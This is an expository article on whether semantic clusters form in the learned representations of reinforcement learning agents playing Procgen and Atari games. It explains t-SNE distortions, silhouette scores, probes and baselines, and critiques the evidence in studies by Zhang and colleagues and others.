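# Semantic clusters in reinforcement learning agents: whether training forms them, and how they compare with clusters in vision and language models

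## What are semantic clusters, and what would it mean for them to form during training?

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, and inputs with similar meanings often get similar lists. In a trained image network, for example, the lists for photographs of dogs tend to be close to one another and some distance from those for lorries. These groups are called semantic clusters, and they are familiar from networks that recognise images or process text. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to act by trial and error. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*, trained agents on video games and report that semantic clusters form in them too. They say the agent's clusters form dynamically as it explores, whereas those in image and language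 models are static.

Whether the contrast is right depends a good deal on what "dynamic" means. The word can mean at least four things, and telling them apart requires some background on how agents learn and what a cluster is.

### The agent and its game

In reinforcement learning, the agent is in some state at each time step and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward (a number, often zero) and a new state. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means changing the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

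The game Ninja is a convenient example. It is one of the 16 games in Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In these games, the computer generates every level afresh. A ninja has to jump across narrow ledges, avoid bombs and reach a mushroom at the end of the level. Reaching the mushroom earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns a reward, according to *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023). The state can be treated as one game frame of 64 by 64 pixels in three colour channels, or 12,288 numbers, although the frame shows only part of the level. The agent chooses among 15 actions.

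With the only reward at the very end, the agent has little to learn from unless it can tell a promising frame from a hopeless one. That is the job of the value function, the agent's estimate of the reward it will collect from a state onward, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s \,\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a mushroom the agent is certain to reach in 100 steps is worth about 3.7 points now. At 0.999 it is worth about 9.

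Two learning methods are common in this literature, DQN and PPO. DQN (deep Q-network) learns a value for each action in each state and picks the action with the highest value. It stores its experiences in a replay memory for training and keeps a second copy of the network, which it updates only periodically (*Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware*, 2021). PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the action probabilities directly, in small steps, and also learns a value function to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. DQN therefore trains on a mixture of frames from many past versions of its policy, while PPO trains on newly collected ones. In the default PPO set-up of Cobbe and colleagues, 256 copies of a game run for 256 steps each, and the network goes over the resulting 65,536 frames three times before a new batch replaces them. A full run of 200 million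 steps produces about 3,000 such batches, each from a slightly different policy.

### From a frame to a cluster

In one frame of Ninja, the ninja stands at the edge of a ledge, with a gap ahead and another ledge beyond it. The network passes the frame's 12,288 numbers through a series of layers, and a late layer outputs a much shorter list, typically a few hundred numbers. That list is the frame's representation at that layer, and the part of the network that computes it is the encoder. A small final step computes the 15 action probabilities from the representation, and another computes the value.

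In ordinary end-to-end training, nobody specifies what the representation should contain. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say it should ideally contain whatever bears on the task and as little else as possible. Their example is a self-driving car, for which the positions of other vehicles matter but the colour of the buildings does not. They would also like nearby representations to be similar in ways that matter for the task, with the similarity fading as the distance grows. That is close to asking for semantic clusters, but these are goals, and an agent can score well without meeting them.

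A cluster is a group of frames whose representations lie closer to one another than to those of other frames. The network does not mark the boundaries between clusters. The researcher chooses a layer, a distance measure, a number of groups and a set of frames to feed in, and changing any of these can change the clusters.

A cluster is semantic when its frames share a meaning that their pixels don't explain. For example, one Ninja level might have grey bricks under a night sky and another a bright alien landscape, but in both the ninja stands before the same gap. The two frames look very different pixel by pixel because scenery fills most of the picture, yet they show the same game situation and require the same jump. A semantic cluster would contain both frames, whereas clustering by appearance would group each with other frames from its own level. The test games in *Efficient Scheduling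 of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) include such pairs, made by redrawing Procgen levels from the training set on backgrounds the agent has never seen.

Frames can also look alike but mean different things. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple game in which a white block has to jump over an obstacle at one particular distance from it. In one version, the obstacles were coloured, and the agent had to jump over the red ones and strike the green ones. Two frames that differed only in a small patch of colour therefore required different actions. A training method that taught the agent to ignore colour had helped in the original game, but it did harm in this version because it lumped the red and green tasks together.

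The choice of game therefore matters. Cobbe and colleagues complain that agents in the classic Atari games perpetually meet near-identical states. Two frames with the same meaning then usually have nearly the same pixels too, so a cluster containing both doesn't show whether they were grouped by meaning or by pixels. Procgen makes it easier to tell, but only if the cluster includes frames from many levels, because frames from a single episode (one play of the game) share their scenery even in Procgen.

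"Meaning" is somewhat ambiguous here. A jump near the start of a level and the same jump just before the mushroom require the same action, but the second has a higher value because the reward is nearer. An encoder could reasonably group them together or separate them.

### Four senses of "dynamic"

Someone who calls an agent's clusters dynamic might mean any of the following.

- (a) Formation: the clusters were absent at the start of training and are present at the end.
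- (b) Persistence: consecutive states within an episode stay in one cluster, so that a cluster covers a stretch of behaviour, such as a whole small jump, and not a single image or word.
- (c) Moving data: the agent's policy decides which states it meets, so the training data changes whenever the policy does.
- (d) Continued change: the clusters go on changing after they have formed, by splitting, merging or exchanging members.

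An agent can easily show some of these four without the others, though a typical agent learning a typical game might well show them all.

Persistence can hold even if training has not formed the clusters. Consecutive frames of a game usually differ very little, and even a network with random weights tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. If we sort an untrained network's representations from one episode of Ninja into groups, we should expect long runs of the same group. Persistence alone is therefore fairly weak evidence that training formed the clusters. It becomes interesting when the same group also appears in other levels, at moments when the ninja is doing the same thing.

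Agarwal and colleagues showed clusters forming in an agent trained on fixed data from a jumping game. They computed the best course of play in advance for 18 versions of the game, with different floor heights and obstacle positions, and trained the agent to imitate it, so the agent's own behaviour never affected its training data. An extra term in the training objective pulled together the representations of states in which the best present and future actions agree. After training, a two-dimensional plot of the representations showed that frames at the same distance from the obstacle lined up across versions of the game. When the researchers used a different method to learn from the same similarity measure, most of those frames did not line up, so the alignment can't come from the pixels or the architecture alone.

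Whether persistence holds for this agent depends on how finely one divides the same plot into clusters. The agent passes each distance only once as it runs towards an obstacle, so a group of frames at equal distance contains one moment from each version of the game, not a stretch of behaviour. But the plot also splits into two large regions, the frames before the jump and the frames after it, and an episode stays in each for a long time.

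CARL, the method in *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026), is a more recent example of clusters forming on fixed data. "Offline" means that the agent learns only from previously recorded experience. Of the training objectives the paper compares, only one produces tight, separate clusters of similar behaviour, which suggests that the clusters came from the objective and did not require a changing stream of data.

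An agent's data can change during reinforcement learning without clusters forming. Echchahed and Castro list one set-up in which the encoder learns its representations before reinforcement learning begins. If the researcher then freezes the encoder and trains only the final step from representation to action, the policy improves and the agent reaches new parts of the game, so the data changes as much as it does for any other agent. But any given frame keeps the same representation throughout reinforcement learning.

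This case also shows that a cluster can seem to form when only the frames the agent visits have changed. By training a policy on blacked-out frames, Cobbe and colleagues put the score possible without seeing the screen in Ninja's hard setting at 2 points out of 10, or about one mushroom in five levels. An untrained agent presumably does worse, so a plot of the frames it visits will contain few moments at the mushroom, while a plot for the trained agent will contain many. A "touching the mushroom" cluster would therefore seem to form even if the encoder were frozen. Testing whether the encoder itself has changed requires putting the same frames through the early and late networks.

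Whether clusters keep changing is a separate question from whether they formed in training or whether the data changes. If we train an agent normally until it has clear clusters, and then freeze its encoder while the policy keeps learning, the data keeps changing but each frame's position among the clusters stays fixed. Clusters can also change while the data stays the same. For example, if we train an image classifier to tell dogs from cats, and then train it further on the same photographs with the breeds as labels, we would expect the dog cluster to split into smaller ones.

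### What the claim runs together

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues define semantic clustering as a network's ability to group inputs in its feature space by how similar they are in meaning. In the slides for their conference talk, they add persistence over time, defining semantic clustering in reinforcement learning as sequences of states that group into clusters which reflect behaviours and "persist across time". Their examples include small jumps and touching the mushroom.

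The paper also uses "dynamic" in more than one way. In the results section, the word describes clusters that cover a stretch of behaviour, which is persistence. In the conclusion, the word describes clusters that form as the agent explores, which combines formation with moving data. Neither passage is about continued change, although most readers would probably take "static" to mean a lack of it.

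The contrast with image and language models depends on which of these is meant. If the claim is about persistence, the contrast is largely a fact about the inputs, because a photograph in a training set has no next frame for a cluster to persist into. If it is about formation, a contrast is hard to see, since image classifiers normally start from random weights too and must also form their clusters during training. Changing training data is a real difference. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2020), deep networks need the distribution of their training data to stay constant, and reinforcement learning breaks that requirement because what the agent has learned so far influences the data it generates next. But this is true of every agent that learns from its own play, whether or not its representations cluster, so it isn't a finding about clusters. The claim has empirical content only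 if the changing data affects the clusters, so that an agent that gathers its own experience ends up with different groups, or reaches them by a different route, than a network trained on a fixed set of the same frames.

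## How can one tell whether clusters are real and whether training made them?

Researchers were looking for clusters in game-playing agents ten years before Zhang and colleagues did. In 2015, the team that introduced DQN published a two-dimensional map of its trained network's representations of Space Invaders, an Atari game in which the player shoots at rows of descending ships. The team ran the network on frames from two hours of the agent's play and 30 minutes of a human's, took each frame's representation at the last hidden layer (just before the action values), and plotted it as a point using a method called t-SNE. The human's and the agent's frames formed overlapping clusters with similar structure. The team took this as a sign that the network's representations also work for frames its own policy did not produce.

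Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, made much heavier use of such maps. They let trained DQN agents play Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman, and recorded 120,000 game states, each with the 512 numbers of the last hidden layer. They then drew the map and coloured its dots. Some colours showed the network's output, such as its value estimate. Others showed features the researchers chose for each game and extracted from the frames, such as the position of the paddle or the oxygen left in a submarine. Clicking on a dot brought up its frame. In the last step, listed as "Analyze manually", they looked for regions where the colours and the frames agreed, numbered them, and wrote down what the frames in each had in common.

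In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball can get above the bricks and destroy many of them. Zahavy and colleagues found three regions in which the agent was digging a tunnel on the left, each with the ball in a different position or moving in a different direction, and four more for the play that followed. Once the agent entered the digging regions, it stayed in them until it had finished the tunnel, which is an example of persistence in an agent trained nine years before the ones in Procgen.

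The Seaquest map separated states by how much oxygen the submarine had left and whether it was carrying a rescued diver, and the Pacman map separated them by how many bricks the agent still had to eat. From these maps, Zahavy and colleagues concluded that DQN learns a hierarchical grouping of states by itself and that this explains its success. But they mapped only trained networks, so they could not tell how much of the grouping was there before training.

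### Similar pixels or similar meaning?

Zhang and colleagues object to these maps because Atari's scenes are fixed, and Pacman is a clear example. The frames in each cluster share the same pattern of remaining bricks and the same agent location. Because the maze never changes, these frames also look nearly identical, so grouping frames by their raw pixels might well produce the same clusters.

The tunnel in Breakout has the same weakness, even though the agent stays in the second group of frames after entering it. A brick the ball knocks out stays out until the next screen or game. Any method that groups frames by their brick pattern, including a plain comparison of pixels, will therefore separate frames from before and after the tunnel, and the agent will cross from one group to the other only once before the bricks reset.

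Zahavy and colleagues cite one cluster as evidence that the network represents more than pixels. A bug in the emulator sometimes lets the ball through the wall before the tunnel is complete. These frames form their own cluster, and the network values them as highly as frames with a finished tunnel. The high value suggests that the network has learned something about what happens next. The separate cluster is weaker evidence, because a ball above an unfinished tunnel also looks unusual, so the network could be grouping these frames by their pixels.

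Seaquest provides better evidence. The submarine refills its oxygen if it surfaces with a diver but loses a life if it surfaces without one. Only a few pixels show whether it is carrying a diver, yet frames with a diver have their own regions on the map. Overall pixel similarity is a poor explanation when nearly identical frames fall into different clusters and the difference between them matters in the game.

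With fixed scenes, then, a researcher can test whether an agent separates frames that look alike but mean different things, but has very few pairs of frames for testing whether it groups those that look different and mean the same. Breakout comes close to supplying such pairs, because its second screen has the same bricks as the first and differs only in the score at the top. Zahavy and colleagues computed which pixels most affected the network's value estimates and found that the score digits were among them. They also note that the best agents of the time reached around 450 points out of a possible 896, and that clearing the first screen is worth 448. They suspected that the agents had overfitted to the score and so failed to recognise the second screen as the same task. If they were right, the difference in pixels affected the agents more than the screens' shared meaning did.

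### How t-SNE draws a map

All of this evidence also depends on t-SNE. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced the method as a way to draw points with hundreds or thousands of coordinates in two or three dimensions. It works in three steps.

First, it converts distances between the original points into similarities. The similarity of point $j$ to point $i$ is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

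This is the probability of drawing $j$ when a neighbour of $i$ is drawn at random, with near points much more likely to be drawn than far ones. The algorithm sets the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, called the perplexity, which is typically between 5 and 50. Averaging $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ and dividing by the number of points $n$ gives one similarity per pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$.

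Second, it scatters the points at random near the centre of an empty map and computes similarities there too, with a different formula:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

Third, it moves the points around the map, a little at a time, to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of similarities. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two sets agree:

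$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Van der Maaten and Hinton compare the process to springs that pull two points together if they are too far apart on the map and push them apart if they are too close. Placing two true neighbours far apart adds much more to $C$ than placing two distant points side by side, so the map is most reliable about which points are near each other.

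The second formula differs from the first because a flat map has too little room to preserve all the distances. In ten dimensions, for example, eleven points can all be the same distance from one another, which is impossible on a flat map. If the map used the first formula, the many weak attractions between moderately distant points would crowd everything into the middle. The second formula falls off more slowly with distance, so moderately distant points can sit much further apart on the map. This opens gaps between natural clusters and makes the map easy to read, but the width of a gap depends partly on the formula.

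### What the map distorts

A cluster's position on the page has no meaning of its own, because different random starts or different samples of the same data can produce different arrangements. Zhang and colleagues mapped an agent's representations for the Procgen game CoinRun and found that the layout changed drastically when they halved the number of states, and again when they changed the random seed (the number that fixes the random start). To avoid this, they built a small network that learns a two-dimensional map during training.

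The size of a cluster on a t-SNE map isn't informative either. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) mapped two artificial clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the two looked about the same size. This happens because the first step of t-SNE makes $\sigma_i$ small where points are dense and large where they are sparse, which evens out the density. Distances between clusters can also be misleading. Wattenberg and colleagues mapped three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. The map showed these distances roughly correctly at a perplexity of 50, but at lower settings the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the settings they tried gave a good result. They also mapped 500 points of pure noise, and at a perplexity of 2 the map appeared to contain dramatic clusters.

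A more basic problem is that the map doesn't show how strongly the data are clustered. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that any clustered t-SNE map could equally have come from data with almost no separation between the clusters. This is because adding the same amount $C$ to every squared distance in the formula for $p_{j|i}$ multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$. This factor cancels, so the similarities and the map stay the same.

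Suppose an agent's frames form two groups, with a distance of 1 between any two frames in the same group and 3 between frames in different groups. Adding 99 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 9 to 100 and 108, which makes the distances 10 and about 10.4. The other group was three times as far away as a frame's own group and is now 4% further away, yet t-SNE produces the same map for both sets of data.

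This weakens the Seaquest evidence somewhat. The map suggests that carrying a diver affects the representation, but the effect could be large or slight compared with everything else that varies between frames. Zahavy and colleagues reduced their 512 features to 50 with principal component analysis, a standard linear method, before running t-SNE, so the cancellation is no longer exact. But Bergam and colleagues tried the same preparation on artificial data and still got similar maps from data with very different degrees of clustering.

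A map can also fail to show clusters that exist in the data. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points in two groups, which t-SNE separated, and added one point at the average of all the others. The new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the rest, and the two groups vanished from the map. They also prove that no finished t-SNE map can place one point extremely far from all the others, however far away it was in the data. A rare and very unusual situation for an agent may therefore look like an ordinary member of some cluster.

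Researchers disagree about whether t-SNE is suitable for detecting outliers. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers that use such maps, along with earlier tests of the methods. They count t-SNE as suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, whereas Bergam and colleagues call it the wrong tool for detecting outliers. Earlier theoretical work, which Bergam and colleagues build on, shows that t-SNE will display round, well-separated clusters when the data contain them, so a map is a reasonable way to find candidates. But Jeon and colleagues consider it unsuitable for judging how far apart clusters are, how dense they are or how cleanly they separate, which one would need to do to compare a network before and after training.

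### Measuring clusters without a map

Distances between the original representations don't have these problems. The silhouette score is a common way of summarising them. For each frame, let $a$ be its average distance to the other frames in its own cluster, and $b$ its average distance to the frames of the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

For example, a frame might show the ninja standing before a gap. If the two other frames in its cluster are at distances 1 and 3 from it, $a$ is 2. If the three frames in the nearest other cluster are at distances 6, 8 and 10, $b$ is 8, and the score is 6/8, or 0.75. A frame on the boundary with $a = 5$ and $b = 4$ scores −0.2 because it is closer to the other cluster than to its own. The score for the whole set is the average over all frames and lies between −1 and 1. The two data sets that gave the same t-SNE map above score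 0.67 and 0.04.

A score computed on the map, rather than on the original data, reflects the map's exaggeration of the clusters. Bergam and colleagues construct maps with a perfect score of 1 from data whose own score is arbitrarily close to 0.

Even on the original representations, a high silhouette score doesn't prove that there are gaps between the clusters. If points are spread evenly along a line and each half is called a cluster, the average silhouette is about 0.63. This problem could realistically arise with agents. The ninja runs from left to right, and its representation may change smoothly as it goes. A clustering program will divide that smooth path into as many pieces as the researcher asks for, and the pieces will score well. The score should therefore be compared with a baseline, such as the score from the same procedure on data known to have no clusters.

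The score is also blind to meaning. If an encoder sorts frames by the scenery of their level, the clusters may be tight and the silhouette high, although they are the opposite of semantic. One remedy is to define the groups by meaning first, for instance by asking the game program whether the ninja is standing before a gap, in the air or at the mushroom, and then compute the silhouette for those groups. (Studies of neural collapse in image classifiers use a related measure, which compares the variance within each labelled class with the variance between classes.)

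Representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience, does not use clusters. The researcher picks a set of frames and makes a table of the distances between every pair of representations. The researcher then makes a second table of the distances between the same pairs by another measure, such as pixels, and calculates the correlation between the two tables. Suppose there are four frames, showing the ninja before a gap and beside the mushroom in each of levels 1 and 2. The distances between representations below are invented. In the other two columns, 0 means "same" and 1 means "different".

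| Pair of frames | Representation (invented) | Situation | Scenery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, level 1 and gap, level 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mushroom, level 1 and mushroom, level 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Gap, level 1 and mushroom, level 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Gap, level 2 and mushroom, level 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Gap, level 1 and mushroom, level 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap, level 2 and mushroom, level 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

The representation column has a correlation of 0.93 with situation and −0.19 with scenery, so this imaginary encoder organises frames by what is happening and largely ignores the background. The method can also compare two networks, or two checkpoints of one network, even if their layers have different sizes, because it uses only the distances within each. But a smooth gradient can produce a high correlation just as separate clusters can. And in a game with fixed scenery, the situation and scenery columns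 would be nearly the same, so correlation could not distinguish between them.

A probe tests something narrower, whether a given fact can be read from the representation. The researcher labels some frames, say by whether the submarine is carrying a diver, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the representation. The researcher then tests the classifier on new frames, preferably from other levels. The classifier is usually linear, because a more powerful one could work out the label itself from almost any detailed description of the frame.

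A probe can succeed even when the features don't form clusters. Suppose one of 512 features is always 0 in frames without a diver and 4 in frames with one, while the other 511 vary independently from frame to frame with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that uses only that one feature is always right. But the other 511 account for most of the distance between frames, so the silhouette score of the two groups is below 0.01.

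A successful probe also does not show that the agent makes good use of the fact. In Seaquest, Zahavy and colleagues found that frames with a diver had their own regions on the map, but having a diver did not raise the network's value estimates. The agent never collected more than two divers, though the game gives a bonus for six, and it sometimes shot at them as if they were enemies.

### Did training make them?

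Applying any of these measures once to a trained network doesn't show that training formed the clusters. The researcher also needs something to compare the result with.

The most direct way to tell whether training made the clusters is to compare the trained network with an untrained one of the same design. Many image networks respond similarly to an object before and after it moves a few pixels, even when their weights are random. The untrained network's score therefore shows how much clustering the architecture produces without learning. Zhang and colleagues make this comparison with 50,000 states for each network, but they don't make clear whether both networks received the same states.

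Another baseline is to sort the frames into the same number of groups using only their raw pixels. If these groups match those of the trained network, the clusters are real, but there is no reason to call them semantic.

The researcher should also repeat both the analysis and the training with several seeds. Rerunning t-SNE or a clustering program on the same network shows whether the clusters depend on chance in the analysis, while retraining the agent from new random weights shows whether they depend on chance in a single training run. A claim about what reinforcement learning does to representations requires repeated training. In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues average their clustering scores over nine runs, three for each of three games.

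During training, the states the agent visits change along with its encoder, and this is the change researchers most easily forget to control for. To separate the two changes, we can save frames and encoders from both early and late in training, and run each encoder on each set of frames.

The silhouette values in this table are invented. The groups are the same in all four cells and are defined by the ninja's situation in the game.

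| | States the early agent visits | States the late agent visits |
|---|---|---|
| **Early encoder** | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| **Late encoder** | 0.24 | 0.40 |

When each agent is scored on its own play, the silhouette rises from 0.10 for the early agent to 0.40 for the late one. But the early encoder scores 0.22 on the late agent's frames, so 0.12 of the 0.30 gain requires no change to the encoder and comes from the late agent reaching places that are easier to tell apart.

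The remaining 0.18 is the improvement from the early encoder to the late one on the late agent's frames. On the early agent's frames, the same change of encoder raises the score by 0.14. The two figures differ because the late encoder improves the score most on the kind of frames it learned from, and there is no single correct way to divide the total between encoder and states. Averaging over both sets of frames gives 0.16 for the encoder and 0.14 for the states. A claim that training formed the clusters rests on the rise in score down each column, where the frames are the same. If the encoder had been frozen throughout, the two rows would be identical, and the naive comparison would still show a gain of 0.12.

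The 2015 map of Space Invaders covers part of this design. The DQN team ran frames from human play and from the agent's own play through the same encoder and found similar structure in both. This corresponds to the bottom row of the table, with a human in place of the early agent. It is good evidence that the clusters weren't peculiar to the agent's own frames, but it doesn't show how much of the structure came from training, because there was no early encoder for comparison.

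*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) shows how easily one can mistake a property of the frames for a property of the agent. Pandev trained five agents for a million steps each on ten levels of CoinRun. Three received extra reward for exploring, including ICM, which earned it when a learned model predicted the outcome of a situation badly. Pandev reports silhouette scores of 0.46 for ICM, 0.34 for PPO and 0.28 for DQN, and concludes that curiosity leads to better-structured internal representations.

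But the scores come from separate networks, not from the agents' own. For each agent, Pandev trained an autoencoder on the frames the agent had seen. The autoencoder learned to compress each frame into 32 numbers and rebuild the picture from them, and the clusters are made from those numbers. What the agent learned affects the clusters only through its policy, which determined which frames were collected. Two agents with very different encoders could therefore get the same score if they visited the same places.

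The scores can't cleanly compare the places visited either, because the autoencoder also differs from agent to agent. Training it to reconstruct pixels encourages it to encode the scenery, so its clusters might reflect which of the ten levels a frame came from. The autoencoder's blurred reconstructions of DQN's frames, which Pandev interprets as a sign of underdeveloped encodings in the agent, have the same problem.

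Running one shared set of CoinRun frames through each agent's own encoder would have solved this problem. Pandev had the networks needed, since the same paper examines which parts of the screen each agent responded to at five checkpoints, from the start of training to step 995,000.

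## What did the study of agents in procedurally generated games find?

Pandev's clusters came from networks that the agents never used. Zhang and colleagues avoided that problem by building the clustering into the agent. They trained PPO agents on four Procgen games and added a module that maps the agent's representations to two dimensions and clusters them while the agent learns. In Ninja, the clusters correspond to things a person watching the game would recognise, such as small jumps or the approach to the mushroom. But the module changes the agent, so an ordinary PPO agent may not have the same clusters.

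The claim has changed slightly between versions of the study. *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024), an early version, calls semantic clustering an inherent capacity of neural networks. In their 2025 abstract, Zhang and colleagues call it an ability and leave out "inherent". They still describe the module as revealing semantic clustering in reinforcement learning, which suggests that the clusters would exist without the module.

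The four games are Ninja, CoinRun, Jumper and FruitBot. CoinRun is another platform game, with a coin at the far end of each level. In Jumper, a rabbit searches a cave for a carrot, and in FruitBot a robot steers through gaps in walls, collecting fruit and avoiding other objects. Zhang and colleagues released training commands that run for 25 million steps on the easy setting, with no limit on the number of levels. The agent therefore keeps encountering new levels, so its clusters can't depend on memorising a few.

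### How the module works

The agent's encoder turns a frame into a representation, as in any PPO agent. A small network then reduces the representation to two numbers, which are the frame's position on a map. Like t-SNE, the network tries to keep similar frames near each other. It measures similarity with the Student t kernel, which in its general form is

$$k(d) = \left(1 + \frac{d^2}{\nu}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2}$$

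Here $d$ is the distance between two frames, and $\nu$ controls how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. When $\nu$ is 1, this is the formula t-SNE uses on its map, where two points have a similarity of 0.5 at distance 1 and 0.1 at distance 3 (before the similarities are scaled to add up to 1).

The network learns by reducing the cross-entropy between the similarities of the representations, $p_{ij}$, and the similarities on the map, $q_{ij}$. The usual form of cross-entropy is

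$$-\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log q_{ij}$$

This cross-entropy equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence that t-SNE minimises, plus a term (the entropy of $p$) that depends only on the representations. If the representations are fixed, that term is constant and the same map minimises both measures. But if the loss also trains the encoder, it can fall when the representations become more concentrated. For example, if three pairs of frames have similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a perfect map has a cross-entropy of 1.03. If the encoder changes so that the similarities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, a perfect map has a cross-entropy of 0.39. The loss may therefore train the encoder to bunch some frames together, as well as improve the map.

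The next step divides the map into clusters by vector quantisation. The module has a codebook, which here is a list of eight points on the map, and it assigns each frame to the nearest one:

$$k = \arg\min_j \|z - e_j\|$$

In this formula, $z$ is the frame's position and $e_1$ to $e_8$ are the codes. The codes move during training. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Vector Quantized Encoding*, had already used vector quantisation in an agent, applying it to the whole representation and not to a two-dimensional map. They took the method from networks that generate images and sound. The core of its loss has two terms:

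$$\|\mathrm{sg}[z] - e_k\|^2 + \beta\,\|\mathrm{sg}[e_k] - z\|^2$$

The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which means that whatever is inside the brackets is treated as fixed during training. The first term therefore moves the code towards its frames, and the second moves the frames towards their code. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term.

Suppose a frame is 5 units from its code, $\beta$ is 0.25 and the learning rate is 0.1. If the code stays fixed and no other loss moves the frame, each training step brings the frame 5% closer. After 50 steps it is about 0.4 units away. This happens whatever the frame shows, so this part of the loss would tighten meaningless groups as readily as meaningful ones.

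The module adds the frame's cluster number to every entry in the agent's representation, and the policy chooses an action from the result. If the representation has 256 entries, this shifts frames in cluster 7 by a distance of 112 relative to frames in cluster 0 (7 times the square root of 256), but by only 16 relative to frames in cluster 6. The numbering is arbitrary, so clusters 6 and 7 need not have more in common than clusters 0 and 7. The policy can learn to allow for this, but its input includes a cluster label that an ordinary PPO agent doesn't have.

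Finally, a control factor scales the module's losses according to the agent's score. In outline, the agent minimises

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + c\,(L_{\text{map}} + L_{\text{code}})$$

where $c$ is small while the agent plays badly and grows as it improves. According to Zhang and colleagues, this limits early interference with learning. It seems to succeed on that count, since they report scores comparable to plain PPO and find that changing the number of codes does not make the agent play worse.

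### The eight clusters in Ninja

Zhang and colleagues watched clips from each cluster in Ninja and described the behaviour they saw. In shortened form, the descriptions are:

| Cluster | What the ninja is doing |
|---|---|
| 0 | Crossing the first platform and then jumping high to a higher ledge |
| 1 | Making small jumps in the middle of the scene |
| 2 | Walking from the far left to where cluster 0 begins; or, with no higher ledge to jump to, crossing the first platform and preparing to jump |
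| 3 | Walking along a ledge and preparing to jump to a higher one |
| 4 | Jumping high, with the ledge below out of sight |
| 5 | Walking along a ledge and preparing to jump to one at the same height or lower |
| 6 | Jumping high, with the ledge below still in sight |
| 7 | Moving to the right edge of the scene and touching the mushroom |

Clusters 3 and 5 are the best evidence of grouping by meaning. In both, the ninja is walking along a ledge and about to jump, but the height of the next ledge differs between them. This difference takes up a small part of the frame but determines what kind of jump the ninja needs. Scenery varies between levels, so an encoder that grouped frames by overall appearance would probably not separate them by ledge height.

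Clusters 4 and 6 are less convincing. Both contain high jumps, and they differ in whether a ledge is visible at the bottom of the screen. The ledge may matter to the agent, which has to land somewhere, but it also makes the frames look different. The clusters for the beginning and end of a level have a similar problem. Every level has a left edge and a right edge, so frames from these places look partly alike even when the backgrounds differ.

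Zhang and colleagues also compare three episodes of Ninja and show the same clusters recurring at corresponding moments, which the similarity of consecutive frames can't explain. They then average the frames in each cluster and show the outlines. A readable outline would mean that ledges and other objects sit in roughly the same places across the cluster. The frames would then share a screen layout as well as a situation in the game, making it harder to tell which of the two the cluster reflects.

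Ninja has eight clusters because the codebook had eight codes, which doesn't show that the game has eight kinds of situation. Assigning points to the nearest of eight codes divides any map into regions, even one where the points are evenly spread. Cluster 2 has two descriptions. Zhang and colleagues also built a viewer that displays a frame when the user hovers over its point on the map, and with it they found smaller groups inside the clusters.

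In their 2022 work, Zhang and colleagues explained why they used more codes than the game has actions. An agent has to jump over both a moving enemy and a fixed obstacle, but people would normally consider these different situations. That's a sensible reason to allow more clusters, though it doesn't establish how many an agent has.

The module saves much of the labour in Zahavy and colleagues' approach because nobody has to draw boundaries around regions by hand. A person still has to watch the clips and decide what each cluster means. To check these interpretations, Zhang and colleagues asked 15 people to rate, on a five-point scale, whether the clips in a cluster showed the same skill, whether they matched the description, and whether the clusters helped in understanding the agent's decisions. The mean ratings ranged from 4.10 to 4.50.

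These ratings are high, but the evaluators saw the descriptions they were judging. If a clip shows a ninja walking and then jumping, most people will probably agree that the ninja is preparing to jump. They might also have agreed with the description of a neighbouring cluster. Cluster 2's description is especially easy to confirm because a clip has to match only one of its two interpretations.

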